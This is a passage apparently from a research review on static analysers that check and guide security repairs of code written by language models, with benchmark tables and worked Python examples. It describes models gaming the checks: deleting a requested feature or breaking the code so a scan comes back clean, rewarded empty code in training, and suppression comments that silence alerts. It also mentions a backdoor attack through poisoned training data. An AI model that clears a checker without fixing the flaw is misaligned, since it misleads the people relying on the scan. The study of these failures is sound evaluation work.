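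### When an alert is hardly better than chance

Lunghi and colleagues tested Semgrep and Bandit together on three Python benchmarks, each with a security check independent of both tools. SecEvalPlus runs security tests, and BaxBench attacks a running web application. For RiskyPy, they used GPT-5.1 as a judge. They counted only working programs and treated a program as flagged if either analyser raised any alert.

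| Benchmark | Model | Working programs | Insecure | Flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 102 | 87.3% | 5.9% | 83.3% | 5.6% |
| SecEvalPlus | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 347 | 62.0% | 3.5% | 75.0% | 4.2% |
| SecEvalPlus | Qwen2.5-72B | 280 | 81.1% | 5.4% | 80.0% | 5.3% |
| BaxBench | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 12 | 66.7% | 83.3% | 70.0% | 87.5% |
| BaxBench | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 166 | 41.0% | 34.3% | 38.6% | 32.4% |
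| BaxBench | Qwen2.5-72B | 67 | 61.2% | 37.3% | 68.0% | 41.5% |
| RiskyPy | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 53 | 56.6% | 75.5% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| RiskyPy | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 211 | 45.5% | 89.6% | 47.6% | 93.8% |
| RiskyPy | Qwen2.5-72B | 181 | 58.0% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 81.0% |

A precision of 80 percent is good only if it is well above the base rate, the share of all programs that were insecure. If a tool flagged programs at random, its precision would equal the base rate and its recall would equal the share it flagged. Most rows of the table are close to these values. On SecEvalPlus, 80.0 percent of the flagged programs from Qwen2.5-72B were insecure, compared with 81.1 percent of all its working programs.

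The high recall on RiskyPy has the same weakness. DeepSeek produced 211 working programs, and the analysers flagged 90 of the 96 insecure ones and 99 of the 115 secure ones. Alerts therefore barely distinguished insecure programs from secure ones. RiskyPy includes only tasks for which Bandit or Semgrep flagged a test model's solution, so frequent alerts were to be expected.

On SecEvalPlus, the analysers flagged little because many of the weaknesses have no pattern for a rule to match. They flagged 12 of DeepSeek's working programs and missed 206 insecure ones, so the precision figures for this benchmark are based on very few alerts.

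In BaxBench, the most frequent Semgrep alert warns against a setting that the benchmark requires. The applications run inside a container and are instructed to accept connections from outside it so that the tests can reach them. An application with this alert counts as caught if any attack on it succeeds, even one unrelated to the setting. Some of the 32.4 percent recall for DeepSeek is probably coincidence of this kind, since flagging applications at random at the same rate would have reached 34.3 percent.

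The RiskyPy results also depend on a judgement that experts find difficult. Two software engineers who labelled 50 programs agreed on only 33, mainly because one was stricter. The GPT-5.1 judge agreed with each of them on about 73 percent of the programs. Random errors in the labels bring precision closer to the base rate, so the alerts may have been somewhat more informative than they appear in the table.

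CodeQL did better than Semgrep in Firouzi and Ghafari's study. Of the programs CodeQL flagged, 67 percent were insecure, compared with 52 percent of those Semgrep flagged and 39 percent of all programs in the study. CodeQL's data-flow rules may explain the difference, but Lunghi and colleagues did not test CodeQL, so there is no direct comparison on their benchmarks.

Measured precision is even higher when reviewers judge each alert by itself. Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) scanned complete web applications written by six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and audited a random subset. They judged 82 percent of CodeQL's alerts and 74 percent of Semgrep's to be real flaws. The appendix describing the audit gives no sample size. Reviewers will accept more alerts if they ask whether each one points to a real flaw than if they ask whether the program has a particular weakness.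 An audit of alerts also can't measure recall, because reviewers don't examine code without alerts.

### What a clean scan means

Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026), in *SecDrift*, examined programs that raised no alerts, which audits of alerts leave out. Their main experiment tested whether mentioning an industry in the prompt changes the security of the code. Six models wrote Python programs for nine tasks, each aimed at a different weakness, and Bandit and Semgrep scanned the results. For six of the nine tasks, neither tool raised any alerts.

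The researchers then inspected 90 of the unflagged programs, 15 from each of those tasks. They found 24 insecure programs, most of them from two tasks. In one, 14 of the 15 programs that produced web pages were open to cross-site scripting, in which a visitor's text runs as code in another visitor's browser. In the other, seven of 15 programs used weak cryptography. All 15 programs that had to check security certificates were secure, as were all 15 that handled passwords for other services. The reliability of a clean scan therefore varied widely between tasks, and the scan results did not show for which tasks it was reliable.

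The two reviewers first disagreed on 15 programs, mostly in cryptography and cross-site scripting, and settled those cases by discussion. Even so, 14 out of 15 leaves little doubt that the tools missed most of the cross-site scripting. A line such as this helps to explain why:

```python
return f"<p>Thank you, {name}.</p>"
```

A syntax rule treats this as an ordinary string with a name in it. The string is dangerous only if a visitor chose the name and a browser receives the string, and the code that would show this may be in other files or in none. A rule that flagged every such string would raise alerts throughout a normal website's code.

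In this study, Bandit flagged 515 programs, and Semgrep flagged 363 of those and no others. CodeQL and Semgrep overlapped less in Firouzi and Ghafari's data, where using both raised the number of insecure programs caught from 143 to about 244. A second tool is more likely to help if it works differently from the first, although it adds false alarms of its own.

### High accuracy when the weakness is known

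CodeQL did far better when Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked its results by hand in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*. It was right about 37 of 40 generated programs, with a precision of 95 percent and a recall of 90.5 percent.

The recall figure needs adjusting before anyone compares it with the others. The researchers chose half the sample from programs that CodeQL had flagged and half from programs that it had not. Of the 20 flagged programs, 19 were insecure, and so were 2 of the 20 unflagged ones, which gives 19 out of 21, or 90.5 percent. In the full set, CodeQL flagged fewer than half the programs. Let *f* be the share of programs flagged, *p* the precision, and *m* the share of unflagged programs that are insecure. Then

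recall = *f p* / (*f p* + (1 − *f*) *m*).

With *f* = 0.5, *p* = 0.95 and *m* = 0.10, this gives the reported recall of 90.5 percent. But CodeQL flagged between 21 and 37 percent of the programs from the unmodified models on the study's main tasks, and with *f* = 0.3, recall falls to about 80 percent. The value of *m* is also uncertain, because 2 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 1 to 32 percent. Over that range, with *f* still at 0.3, recall falls from 97 to 56 percent.

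Even the low end is well above the 34 percent in Firouzi and Ghafari's study. Several differences help explain the gap. Sun and colleagues knew which weakness each task could produce and ran the matching queries. They used 41 queries, 12 of which had been written for these scenarios. Earlier researchers had inspected the queries' results by hand and reported one false alarm and one miss to CodeQL's developers, who fixed both. Firouzi and Ghafari describe no such tailoring.

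The code was also easier to analyse. Each prompt supplied the imports, variables and function header, and the researchers discarded completions that did not compile. The main tasks covered SQL injection, path traversal, memory errors and similar weaknesses that analysers have targeted for decades. Firouzi and Ghafari drew their tasks from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses, which also includes missing authorisation, a weakness with no standard pattern.

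The three remaining errors show that even a tailored rule can be wrong. CodeQL warned that a number might overflow the space reserved for it, although the number would always have fit. It also missed a C program that requested memory and used it without checking that the request had succeeded.

Jenko and colleagues estimated CodeQL's precision at 98 percent under similar conditions. A team scanning new code with general rules should expect results closer to those of Firouzi and Ghafari.

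### Choosing rules and thresholds

A team can recover part of that accuracy by choosing rules to suit its project. CodeQL has more than 300 rules and Semgrep more than 5,000, according to Kordonsky and colleagues, but most never matter for a given application. In the generated web applications they studied, only 28 CodeQL rules and 39 Semgrep rules raised alerts at least three times for the same feature, such as logging in or uploading a file. Frequent alerts concerned missing limits on the number of requests, error details shown to visitors, and a debugging mode left on.

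A team can start with a broad set of security rules, scan existing code, and see which rules raise alerts. It can then switch off a rule that conflicts with how the application has to run, such as the BaxBench rule about outside connections, and write down the reason. It can also add rules for its own database functions and access checks. Switching off a rule only because it raises many alerts is risky, since the model may be repeating a real mistake.

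Alert thresholds need the same care. Bandit rates each alert for severity (how much harm the flaw could do) and confidence (how likely the alert is to be right). Its SQL rule has medium severity, with medium confidence if the program joins the strings inside the call to `execute` and low confidence if it builds the query on an earlier line, as in the ten-line example above. A team that hides low-confidence alerts would therefore miss the real SQL injection in that example.

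Lunghi and colleagues set Bandit to report only alerts of at least medium severity and confidence, which may have lowered recall. In *SecDrift*, however, the setting made no difference, because every Bandit alert had at least medium confidence. A team can compare the alerts with and without this setting on its own code before deciding whether to use it.

Severity thresholds suit a gate better than a report. If a gate blocks code for every minor alert, programmers will soon get annoyed and work around it. For example, Bandit's low-severity alert for importing the `subprocess` module would block many harmless programs. The team can block code that triggers high-severity alerts and send the other alerts to a reviewer.

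Another kind of threshold is to report a flaw only when two tools agree. In Firouzi and Ghafari's data, this would have cut CodeQL's false alarms from 70 to 40, but it would also have discarded 17 real flaws that CodeQL found. That is reasonable when warnings automatically block code, but a poor choice when a person will check them anyway.

No selection of existing scanner rules fully protects against an attacker who studies them. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that an adversary who tampers with a model's training data can choose flaws that scanners miss.

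### Comments that silence a scanner

Programmers can make many analysers skip a line by adding a comment, such as `# nosec` for Bandit or `# nosemgrep` for Semgrep. These suppression comments are useful when a programmer has checked an alert and found it harmless. In generated code, the model may have copied the comment without anyone checking the alert. An attacker who contributes code can also add one on purpose.

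The danger grows when another tool runs the analyser and passes on only the results. In *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, Evron (2026) examined 12 open-source security scanners that use language models, many of them built around Semgrep or CodeQL. Cisco's ai-deep-sast followed Semgrep's suppression comments, and an optional mode of a scanner called raptor followed similar markers for compilers. Neither reported to the user that it had hidden alerts or how many.

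A gate should ignore suppression comments. Both Bandit and Semgrep have an option for this:

```text
bandit -r shop/ --ignore-nosec
semgrep scan --config p/security-audit --disable-nosem --error shop/
```

The team still needs a way to accept harmless alerts, or the same false alarm will block every change. It can keep a list of approved exceptions outside the code, with the reason for each one and the name of the person who approved it. Neither the model nor an outside contributor should be able to edit that list.

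Rules can also fail to run without anyone noticing. Evron found that one scanner's documentation described how to add custom queries, but the scan never ran them. Another scanner included a complete check for one type of flaw, but none of its supplied configurations switched it on. Analysers can return no alerts for a file they can't parse, so broken code may look secure.

An empty report can therefore mean that the code is sound, that the rules missed a flaw, or that no rule examined the code. A team can check that its rules are running by keeping a file of known mistakes, such as version B of the lookup, and scanning it whenever the configuration changes. The file needs an example for each rule the team relies on, because a scan can find the SQL injection without running the rule for path traversal.

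## Giving the analyser's alerts back to the model

Many systems return alerts to the model and ask it to repair its code, because an alert names a line and a problem and is therefore more specific than the request most programmers would write. The model doesn't have to guess the weakness, even if the programmer doesn't know about it. But the model receives alerts only for flaws the analyser can find, and a false alarm can lead it to change code that was already secure.

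### The repair loop

A repair loop usually works like this:

1. The model writes a program.
2. A static analyser scans it.
3. If the analyser raises alerts, a script puts them in a new prompt along with the task and the code.
4. The model writes a revised program, and the script scans that one too.
5. The loop stops when a scan is clean or the script reaches its limit, such as five or ten rounds.

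For version B of the shop's customer lookup, the new prompt might contain this:

```text
Task: find a customer by email address.
Your code raised this alert:
  line 8: SQL text joined with a variable (CWE-89)
Fix the problem and return the whole program.
```

The script can return every alert at once or only the most serious ones. It can accept every revision, or only revisions that pass the tests and raise fewer alerts. It has to reject code the analyser can't parse, because a broken program could otherwise count as clean. It should also ignore suppression comments, or the model could end the loop by writing `# nosec` beside the flaw.

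A comment planted in the project stays in the prompt every round, so it could influence the repair as well as the first draft. None of the experiments below tested this.

The wording of the feedback seems to matter little. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve generated code, including 124 on loops that return a tool's output to the model. One well-known loop, FDSP (feedback-driven security patching), has the model reword Bandit's report and propose several fixes. It then refines the code with each fix until Bandit raises no alerts. According to Kadam, the rewording added only 1 to 2 percent. In a test with CodeQL, the raw alerts helped every model, while explanations from a stronger model helped mainly the models that followed instructions well.

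### Large gains by the loops' own analysers

Kadam quotes two sets of results for FDSP with GPT-4. Bandit, which supplied the feedback to the model, measured a fall in the vulnerability rate from 40.2 to 7.4 percent, a reduction of 82 percent. CodeQL, which was not used for feedback, measured a fall from 17.9 to 7.7 percent, a reduction of 57 percent.

In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025) built a similar loop for GPT-4o and ran it on the same 470 Python tasks. They used Bandit for security and Pylint for style and likely bugs. In each round, the script marked one or more alerts at the matching lines and sent the program back to GPT-4o for correction.

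The script gave each program a penalty: 30 points for a high-severity Bandit alert, 20 for a medium one, 10 for a low one and 3 for each Pylint message. If the original program passed its tests and the revision failed, the script kept the original. If both passed or both failed, it kept the revision unless the revision had a higher penalty.

When the model received two alerts per round, the share of programs that Bandit flagged fell from 45.1 to 13.4 percent in ten rounds. Other settings ended between 13.8 and 15.3 percent. Many programs stopped improving by the third or fourth round, and about 5 percent of revisions contained new security alerts.

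The pass rate also rose, from 36.7 to 46.6 percent. The script returned test errors as well as alerts, so the alerts may have contributed little to that rise. More than half of the final programs still failed their tests, and the choice between versions of those programs depended only on the penalty. The study doesn't report how many programs both passed their tests and raised no security alerts.

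One of its examples shows how a repair can clear an alert and break the program. The task was to count the rows in a table whose name the caller supplies. Bandit objected to joining the name into the query, and GPT-4o changed the call to this:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?", (table_name,))
```

A placeholder can't stand for a table name, just as it can't stand for a column name, so the database rejects the query. The function's error handler then prints a message and returns `None`. Blyth and colleagues describe the alert as successfully resolved, but the function can no longer count anything. Unlike Bandit, a test that ran the query would catch this.

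In *Improving LLM-Assisted Secure Code Generation through Retrieval-Augmented-Generation and Multi-Tool Feedback*, Sriram, Pandita and colleagues (2026) combined three tools in a loop for short C and C++ programs. The GCC compiler reported code that did not compile, and CodeQL reported security flaws. KLEE explored possible paths through each program and looked for inputs that broke a stated condition. The model had up to three attempts. The system saved successful repairs and added similar ones to later prompts.

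| Problem in the final program | CodeLlama-7B, before | CodeLlama-7B, after | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, before | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not compile | 49.71% | 28.72% | 39.79% | 20.43% |
| Critical CodeQL alert | 58.55% | 22.19% | 36.35% | 1.45% |
| Failed a KLEE check | 19.98% | 12.18% | 60.09% | 5.72% |

The paper's conclusion reports security improvements of 96 percent for DeepSeek-Coder and over 36 percent for CodeLlama. The first figure is a relative reduction, but the second is in percentage points. CodeLlama's relative reduction was 62 percent.

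DeepSeek-Coder's nearly perfect security result may also partly reflect programs that did not compile. If all the rates cover the same programs, at least 19 percent of its final programs raised no critical alert but did not compile. CodeQL normally analyses C and C++ code while it compiles, so the lack of alerts is weak evidence that those programs are secure. Sriram and colleagues also didn't test the loop without the saved repairs, so they can't separate the effect of the alerts from the effect of those repairs.

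Both studies used the same analyser to guide the repairs and check the results. A model that learned only to avoid the analyser's alerts would therefore have scored as well as one that wrote secure code.

### Scanning while the model writes

A repair loop corrects a program only after the model has finished it, and each correction usually rewrites the whole program. Lunghi and colleagues developed two methods that intervene earlier. In both, a script runs Semgrep after each completed line if the unfinished code can be parsed. If Semgrep raises an alert, the script stops the model, removes the flagged code and changes the model's input before letting the model continue.

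The method called Comment puts the alert in the code. A system message tells the model to begin each block with a comment that states what it will do next. After an alert, the script goes back to the last such comment before the flagged line and adds another comment below it. The customer lookup might then continue like this:

```python
# We will now look up the customer.
# I will avoid this issue: SQL text joined with a variable.
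cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE email = %s", (email,))
```

The script writes the second line and the model writes the third. The analyser's message becomes part of the comment, so its wording matters. With the shop's own Semgrep rule, whose message is "Pass values as query parameters", the comment would say that the code will avoid the correct fix.

Steering puts the alert in the prompt. The script removes the flagged line and everything after it, then adds a note to the end of the user's message:

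```text
Rule: joined-sql (CWE-89)
Message: SQL text joined with a variable.
Recommendation: Pass values as query parameters.
```

GPT-5.2 wrote a recommendation for every rule before the experiment. The prompt tells the model to follow a recommendation only if it doesn't conflict with the task.

If the same alert returns, Steering deletes the whole program and starts again. This lets the model change an early decision, such as importing an unsafe library, that it would otherwise keep following. The prompt holds at most two alerts, and the script goes back at most five times. If the alert remains after that, the model finishes the program without further scans.

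### Results on three benchmarks

Lunghi and colleagues compared both methods with no guidance and with three existing approaches: Self-Refine, FDSP and PromSec. In Self-Refine, the model criticises and revises its own code without an analyser. FDSP was designed to use Bandit, and they ran it once with Bandit and once with Semgrep. PromSec repairs a graph of the code and uses the result to write a new prompt, and Bandit's results determine when it stops.

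The experiments used the three models and three Python benchmarks described in the previous section, with 140 tasks from SecEvalPlus, 84 from BaxBench and 73 from RiskyPy. Each benchmark's own security check, which was independent of the analysers that guided the models, determined whether a program was secure. The table gives the percentage of tasks for which each method produced a working, secure program.

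| Benchmark | Model | No guidance | Self-Refine | FDSP (Bandit) | FDSP (Semgrep) | PromSec | Comment | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 31.4 | 31.2 | 31.2 | 30.2 | 29.3 | 34.3 | 34.8 |
| SecEvalPlus | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 9.3 | 10.0 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 5.7 | 13.6 | 6.4 |
| SecEvalPlus | Qwen2.5-72B | 12.9 | 12.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 6.4 | 13.8 | 14.0 |
| BaxBench | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 38.9 | 37.7 | 2.4 | 24.6 | 38.1 | 38.9 | 28.6 |
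| BaxBench | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 4.8 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| BaxBench | Qwen2.5-72B | 10.3 | 9.9 | 0.0 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 13.5 | 10.3 |
| RiskyPy | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 52.5 | 63.5 | 66.2 | 61.6 | 44.7 | 45.7 | 64.4 |
| RiskyPy | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 31.5 | 31.5 | 27.4 | 27.4 | 1.4 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| RiskyPy | Qwen2.5-72B | 34.7 | 25.6 | 30.6 | 30.1 | 11.4 | 35.2 | 30.6 |

The only statistically significant gains were for DeepSeek on RiskyPy, with Steering, FDSP using Bandit, and Self-Refine. Neither Qwen model gained significantly from any method. Steering raised the number of tasks with a working, secure program from about 38 to 47 out of 73. The drop to 45.7 percent with Comment was not significant.

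RiskyPy was the most favourable benchmark for giving alerts back to the model, because the analysers raised alerts frequently on it. On SecEvalPlus, they had few alerts to return. On BaxBench, Steering and both versions of FDSP made DeepSeek's results significantly worse.

The combined figures hide a change that matters to a team with good tests. On RiskyPy, DeepSeek's programs divide like this:

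| Method | Worked and secure | Worked but insecure | Did not work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 52.5% | 43.8% | 3.7% |
| Comment | 45.7% | 35.6% | 18.7% |
| Steering | 64.4% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Self-Refine | 63.5% | 26.0% | 10.5% |
| FDSP (Bandit) | 66.2% | 11.4% | 22.4% |

Steering cut the share of programs that worked but were insecure by 26 percentage points. The share of working, secure programs rose by a little under half that amount, and the share of programs that didn't work rose by the rest. Functional tests can catch a broken program before release but usually miss an insecure one. FDSP left the fewest insecure working programs but also broke the most programs.

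Self-Refine, which uses no analyser, did almost as well as Steering, so much of the gain may not require static analysis. The analyser did reduce the number of tokens needed to achieve it. Without guidance, DeepSeek wrote an average of 445 tokens per RiskyPy program. Steering used 1.7 times as many, FDSP with Bandit 9.8 times, Self-Refine 18.3 times and PromSec 24.1 times. Across all the models and benchmarks, Comment and Steering used 0.9 to 1.9 times as many tokens as no guidance, counting discarded tokens.

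With the fast DeepSeek model, steering was slower than FDSP on RiskyPy, despite generating fewer tokens, because of its repeated scans and restarts. The token counts cover only output, so they leave out the cost of resending code to an interface that charges for input.

The difference between Comment and Steering is hard to interpret because Steering not only put the alert in the prompt but also added a recommendation, which Comment did not. Researchers would have to put the same text in both places to find out whether an alert works better in a comment or a prompt. The study also had no condition with only a security reminder, so it can't show how much an alert adds to one. On both Qwen models, Comment never scored below the baseline, but none of its gains was significant.

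### Alerts that led to useful repairs

Only 11 of the 225 available Semgrep rules ever triggered an interruption during Steering. Lunghi and colleagues compared each interrupted program with the version the model had written without guidance. They counted an alert as solved if an insecure program became secure and still worked, and as broken if a working program stopped working. The table gives the share solved minus the share broken, in percentage points, with the number of cases in brackets.

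| What the rule flags | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python's standard XML parser | +28.3 (99) | −6.1 (33) | +3.0 (99) |
| `eval`, which runs text as code | +63.6 (33) | −31.6 (19) | −33.3 (63) |
| `pickle`, a data format that can run code when loaded | +41.7 (12) | −50.0 (6) | −21.4 (14) |
| Commands sent through the system shell | −2.2 (45) | −27.8 (18) | −4.2 (48) |
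| Requests to web addresses built at run time | −4.1 (73) | none | none |
| A server that accepts outside connections | −23.1 (78) | −25.9 (27) | −15.9 (82) |

The XML alert has a local fix, often just one changed import:

```python
import xml.etree.ElementTree as ET   # before
import defusedxml.ElementTree as ET  # after
```

The replacement parser rejects XML files designed to use up memory or read other files. Most code that reads XML can stay the same, so even a weaker model has few chances to make a mistake.

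Removing `eval` from a calculator is much harder. The программа used `eval` to work out expressions such as `3 * (4 + 2)`, so the model has to write code that does this safely. DeepSeek solved 21 of 33 `eval` cases and broke none. Qwen2.5-72B solved 2 of 63 and broke 23, often because it removed the dangerous call without writing a working replacement.

Lunghi and colleagues recommend returning only alerts with a clear local fix. This is sensible for weaker models, but the evidence comes mainly from the XML rule. On Qwen2.5-72B, returning that rule's alerts solved 9 cases and broke 6, and the 99 cases tested include three runs of the same tasks. For DeepSeek, the recommendation would exclude the `eval` rule, which helped that model most.

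Model size alone didn't explain the difference, since Qwen2.5-72B did little better than the 14-billion-parameter version. DeepSeek is larger, newer and from another developer, so the experiment can't show which of these differences mattered. A rule's severity rating didn't predict the outcome either. Semgrep rates both the XML rule and the shell rule as errors, but only the XML rule produced a net gain on any model.

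### Overcompliance

BaxBench requires applications to listen on the address `0.0.0.0`, which Semgrep flags. The usual response to the alert is to switch to `127.0.0.1`, which accepts connections only from the same machine, so the benchmark's tests can't reach the application.

The Steering prompt instructed the models to put the task before the recommendation, but they still removed the required setting in 79 of the 83 cases where the program had worked without guidance. Lunghi and colleagues call this overcompliance. The models changed working code to satisfy the alert, whereas a programmer who ignores a false alarm leaves the code as it was.

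The damage can look like an improvement in security. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's BaxBench applications that the attacks defeated fell from 32.1 to 22.2 percent, but the share that worked also fell, from 65.9 to 48.0 percent. Both fell because neither the attacks nor the tests could reach many of the applications. Such an application may work normally on a developer's own machine and fail only after deployment.

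The table of rules understates this damage. The study counted a case as "did nothing" whenever the original program was secure, even if Steering then broke it. For the network rule, the study therefore counted only 38 cases as broken across the three models, although 79 working programs lost the required setting. The figures for other rules may be too favourable for the same reason.

Models can reject an alert that conflicts with the task instead of overcomplying, but they do not do so reliably. Many RiskyPy tasks ask for a program that fetches a web address supplied by the user, which another Semgrep rule flags. DeepSeek left the flagged behaviour in place in 53.4 percent of those cases.

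The safer approach is to switch off rules that conflict with the task, so the model never receives their alerts. Lunghi and colleagues also suggest letting the model either fix a problem or explain why the task requires the flagged code. They did not test this, and someone would still have to check the explanations.

### Clean scans without safer programs

Lunghi and colleagues measured success on RiskyPy in two ways: whether a program worked without raising any analyser alerts, and whether it worked and GPT-5.1 judged it secure. They compared Comment, Steering and both versions of FDSP against no guidance on each of the three models. All 12 comparisons improved significantly on the analyser measure, by 12.3 to 48.4 points. Only Steering and FDSP with Bandit, both on DeepSeek, improved significantly on the independent GPT-5.1 measure.

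FDSP with Semgrep on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B is a clear example:

| Programs among the 73 tasks | No guidance | FDSP (Semgrep) |
|---|---|---|
| Worked | 53 | 34 |
| Worked and raised no alerts | 13 | 34 |
| Worked and were secure | 23 | 20 |
| Worked but were insecure | 30 | 14 |

The number of good programs rose from 13 to 34 by the analysers' count but fell from 23 to 20 by the independent judge's. All 34 working programs passed the scan, but 14 of them were still insecure.

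The measures disagree partly because many flagged programs were already secure, so removing their alerts improved the scan results without making the programs safer. Other programs had flaws that the analysers didn't report. On RiskyPy, Steering cleared the alert but left the program insecure in 8.6 to 12.1 percent of cases, depending on the model.

The small number of tasks and the imperfect judge may have hidden some real improvements. For instance, FDSP with Semgrep gained 9.1 points on DeepSeek, but the gain was not significant. But of the ten comparisons without a significant gain, seven scored below the baseline and one matched it, so hidden improvements can't explain most of the difference.

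Kadam's review describes similar problems in other feedback loops. In a user study of the repair tool CORE, human reviewers rejected 55 percent of the revisions that had passed CodeQL. In another experiment, using a static analyser to decide which revisions to accept raised the rate of hidden security losses from 12.5 to 20.8 percent. The analyser's rules didn't detect revisions that deleted protective code.

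### Repairing one draft or choosing among several

A repair loop gives the model several attempts, so comparing its result with a single draft exaggerates the value of the feedback. Kadam tested a fairer comparison called best-of-*n*. The model writes several programs independently, without seeing any alerts. A script then discards those that fail the task's examples and picks the remaining program with the least serious alerts.

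Kadam's repair loop followed the design by Blyth and colleagues. Each round, it gave the model up to three alerts from Pylint, Bandit and Safety, a tool that checks third-party packages for known flaws. It kept only revisions that passed the public tests and reduced the alerts. Both methods could call the model up to four times.

SonarQube, another analyser, counted security alerts in Python programs. Its counts also included reports from the tools that drove the loop. Two other benchmarks, CWEval and BaxBench, used tests and attacks to measure whether programs were both working and secure. Each cell gives the percentages for one draft, the best of four drafts and the repair loop, in that order.

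| Model | Had a security alert | Worked and secure, CWEval | Worked and secure, BaxBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.7 / 31.2 / 13.8 | 74.9 / 78.2 / 79.9 | 58.5 / 60.5 / 61.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44.9 / 37.8 / 16.1 | 45.0 / 48.1 / 53.1 | 26.4 / 34.0 / 30.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44.8 / 35.6 / 15.4 | 49.5 / 55.4 / 56.3 | 33.0 / 40.1 / 38.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 48.7 / 38.3 / 16.5 | 47.3 / 50.4 / 52.7 | 30.2 / 37.1 / 36.3 |

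The loop cut the share of programs with alerts by about two thirds, much like the loop by Blyth and colleagues. It raised the share of working, secure programs by 3 to 8 points compared with a single draft. The loop did better in all eight comparisons, but only the BaxBench gains on the two Gemma models were larger than the margin of error.

None of the eight differences between the loop and the best of four drafts was larger than the margin of error. The loop scored slightly higher on CWEval for all four models and lower on BaxBench for three of them. The loop may have a small advantage on short tasks, but its large advantage in alert counts did not appear in the tests and attacks.

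Kadam also compared 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B, including loops, prompts and training methods. Of the 29 that aimed to improve security, 23 triggered fewer alerts from a rule-based detector than best-of-*n* did. Only six produced a higher share of working, secure programs on CWEval, and many of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Repair can also make a strong model less successful at its main task. On DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks in whole repositories, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 75.2 percent with one attempt and 66.2 percent with analyser feedback between attempts. No other model's score in that test fell by more than the margin of error, and the feedback did not measurably reduce success on recent programming contests.

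A team that already runs an analyser can easily try using it to choose among several drafts. The model never receives the alerts, so it can't overcomply with them, but the selection script may still pick a draft because it leaves out a required setting that the analyser flags. The team therefore has to switch off rules that conflict with the task for this method too.

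## Checking whether the code really became safer

In all 12 of Lunghi and colleagues' comparisons, giving alerts back to the model improved the scan results, but the independent security results improved significantly in only two. One reason for such gaps is that a safeguard can break the code, and broken code often raises no alerts. Another is that a method built around an analyser can learn to avoid its alerts while leaving flaws the analyser can't detect.

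### How deleting a feature clears an alert

Suppose the shop's staff can sort the customer list by a column they choose:

```python
def list_customers(cursor, column):
    cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM customers ORDER BY " + column)
    return cursor.fetchall()
```

Bandit flags the joined SQL text. A model asked to fix the alert might return this:

```python
def list_customers(cursor, column):
    cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM customers")
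    return cursor.fetchall()
```

The alert and the SQL injection are gone, but so is the sorting. The function still returns every customer, so a test that only counts the rows passes. A proper repair keeps the feature and checks the column against a fixed list:

```python
def list_customers(cursor, column):
    if column not in ("name", "city"):
        raise ValueError("Unknown column")
    cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM customers ORDER BY " + column)
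    return cursor.fetchall()
```

Bandit still flags this version because its rule doesn't check where the joined text comes from. A repair loop that stops when Bandit raises no alerts would therefore accept the deletion and reject the correct repair.

The version without sorting can pass even a security test based on a real attack. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out that a program may never reach the dangerous step if it returns a constant or drops the requested operation.

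Training can teach a model the same shortcut. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes rewarding models for code that a second model judged secure. Empty code would always have earned that reward, so the researchers also penalised programs more than 30 percent shorter than the original and rewarded those with a similar structure. They report that their method raised a combined score for security and function by about 10 percent, while earlier training methods lowered it by 14 to 54 percent. But length and structure are imperfect substitutes for a functional test. For example, the version of `list_customers` without sorting has as many lines as the original and nearly the same structure.

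### How the same results can look better or worse

In this invented example, a team sends 100 requests to a model with a safeguard and the same 100 without it.

| Result | Without the safeguard | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Works and is secure | 40 | 36 |
| Works but is insecure | 35 | 6 |
| Broken, with no security flaw | 15 | 43 |
| Broken and insecure | 10 | 5 |
| No code | 0 | 10 |

If the team checks only security and excludes empty answers, the secure share rises from 55 percent (55 of 100) to 88 percent (79 of 90). If it counts only code that both works and is secure, out of all 100 requests, the share falls from 40 to 36 percent. But the safeguard reduced the number of working but insecure programs from 35 to 6, which matters because those programs would pass functional tests. A team needs both the share of working, secure code and the number of working but insecure programs to judge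 whether the gain in security is worth the broken code.

Separate totals for function and security aren't enough to work out the joint rate. If a share *F* of programs works and a share *S* is secure, the share *J* that does both satisfies

max(0, *F* + *S* − 1) ≤ *J* ≤ min(*F*, *S*).

If *F* and *S* are both 70 percent, *J* could be anywhere from 40 to 70 percent. These limits don't apply if *F* and *S* come from different benchmarks, as they do in many studies.

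Denominators also vary between studies, and sometimes within one. *MACGen* (2026) calculates its joint score over all generated programs, but its security score only over those that compile. He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, removed duplicates and programs that didn't compile before calculating the secure share. If a model gives the same insecure answer 20 times and five different secure answers, the secure share under this method is 83 percent (5 of 6), although only 20 percent of the original answers were secure (5 of 25). *DeepGuard* (2026) criticises the same measure for ignoring whether the code works, which can reward trivial or incorrect code.

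### SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec

He and Vechev created that measure for SVEN, one of three published methods in an audit from the University of Luxembourg:

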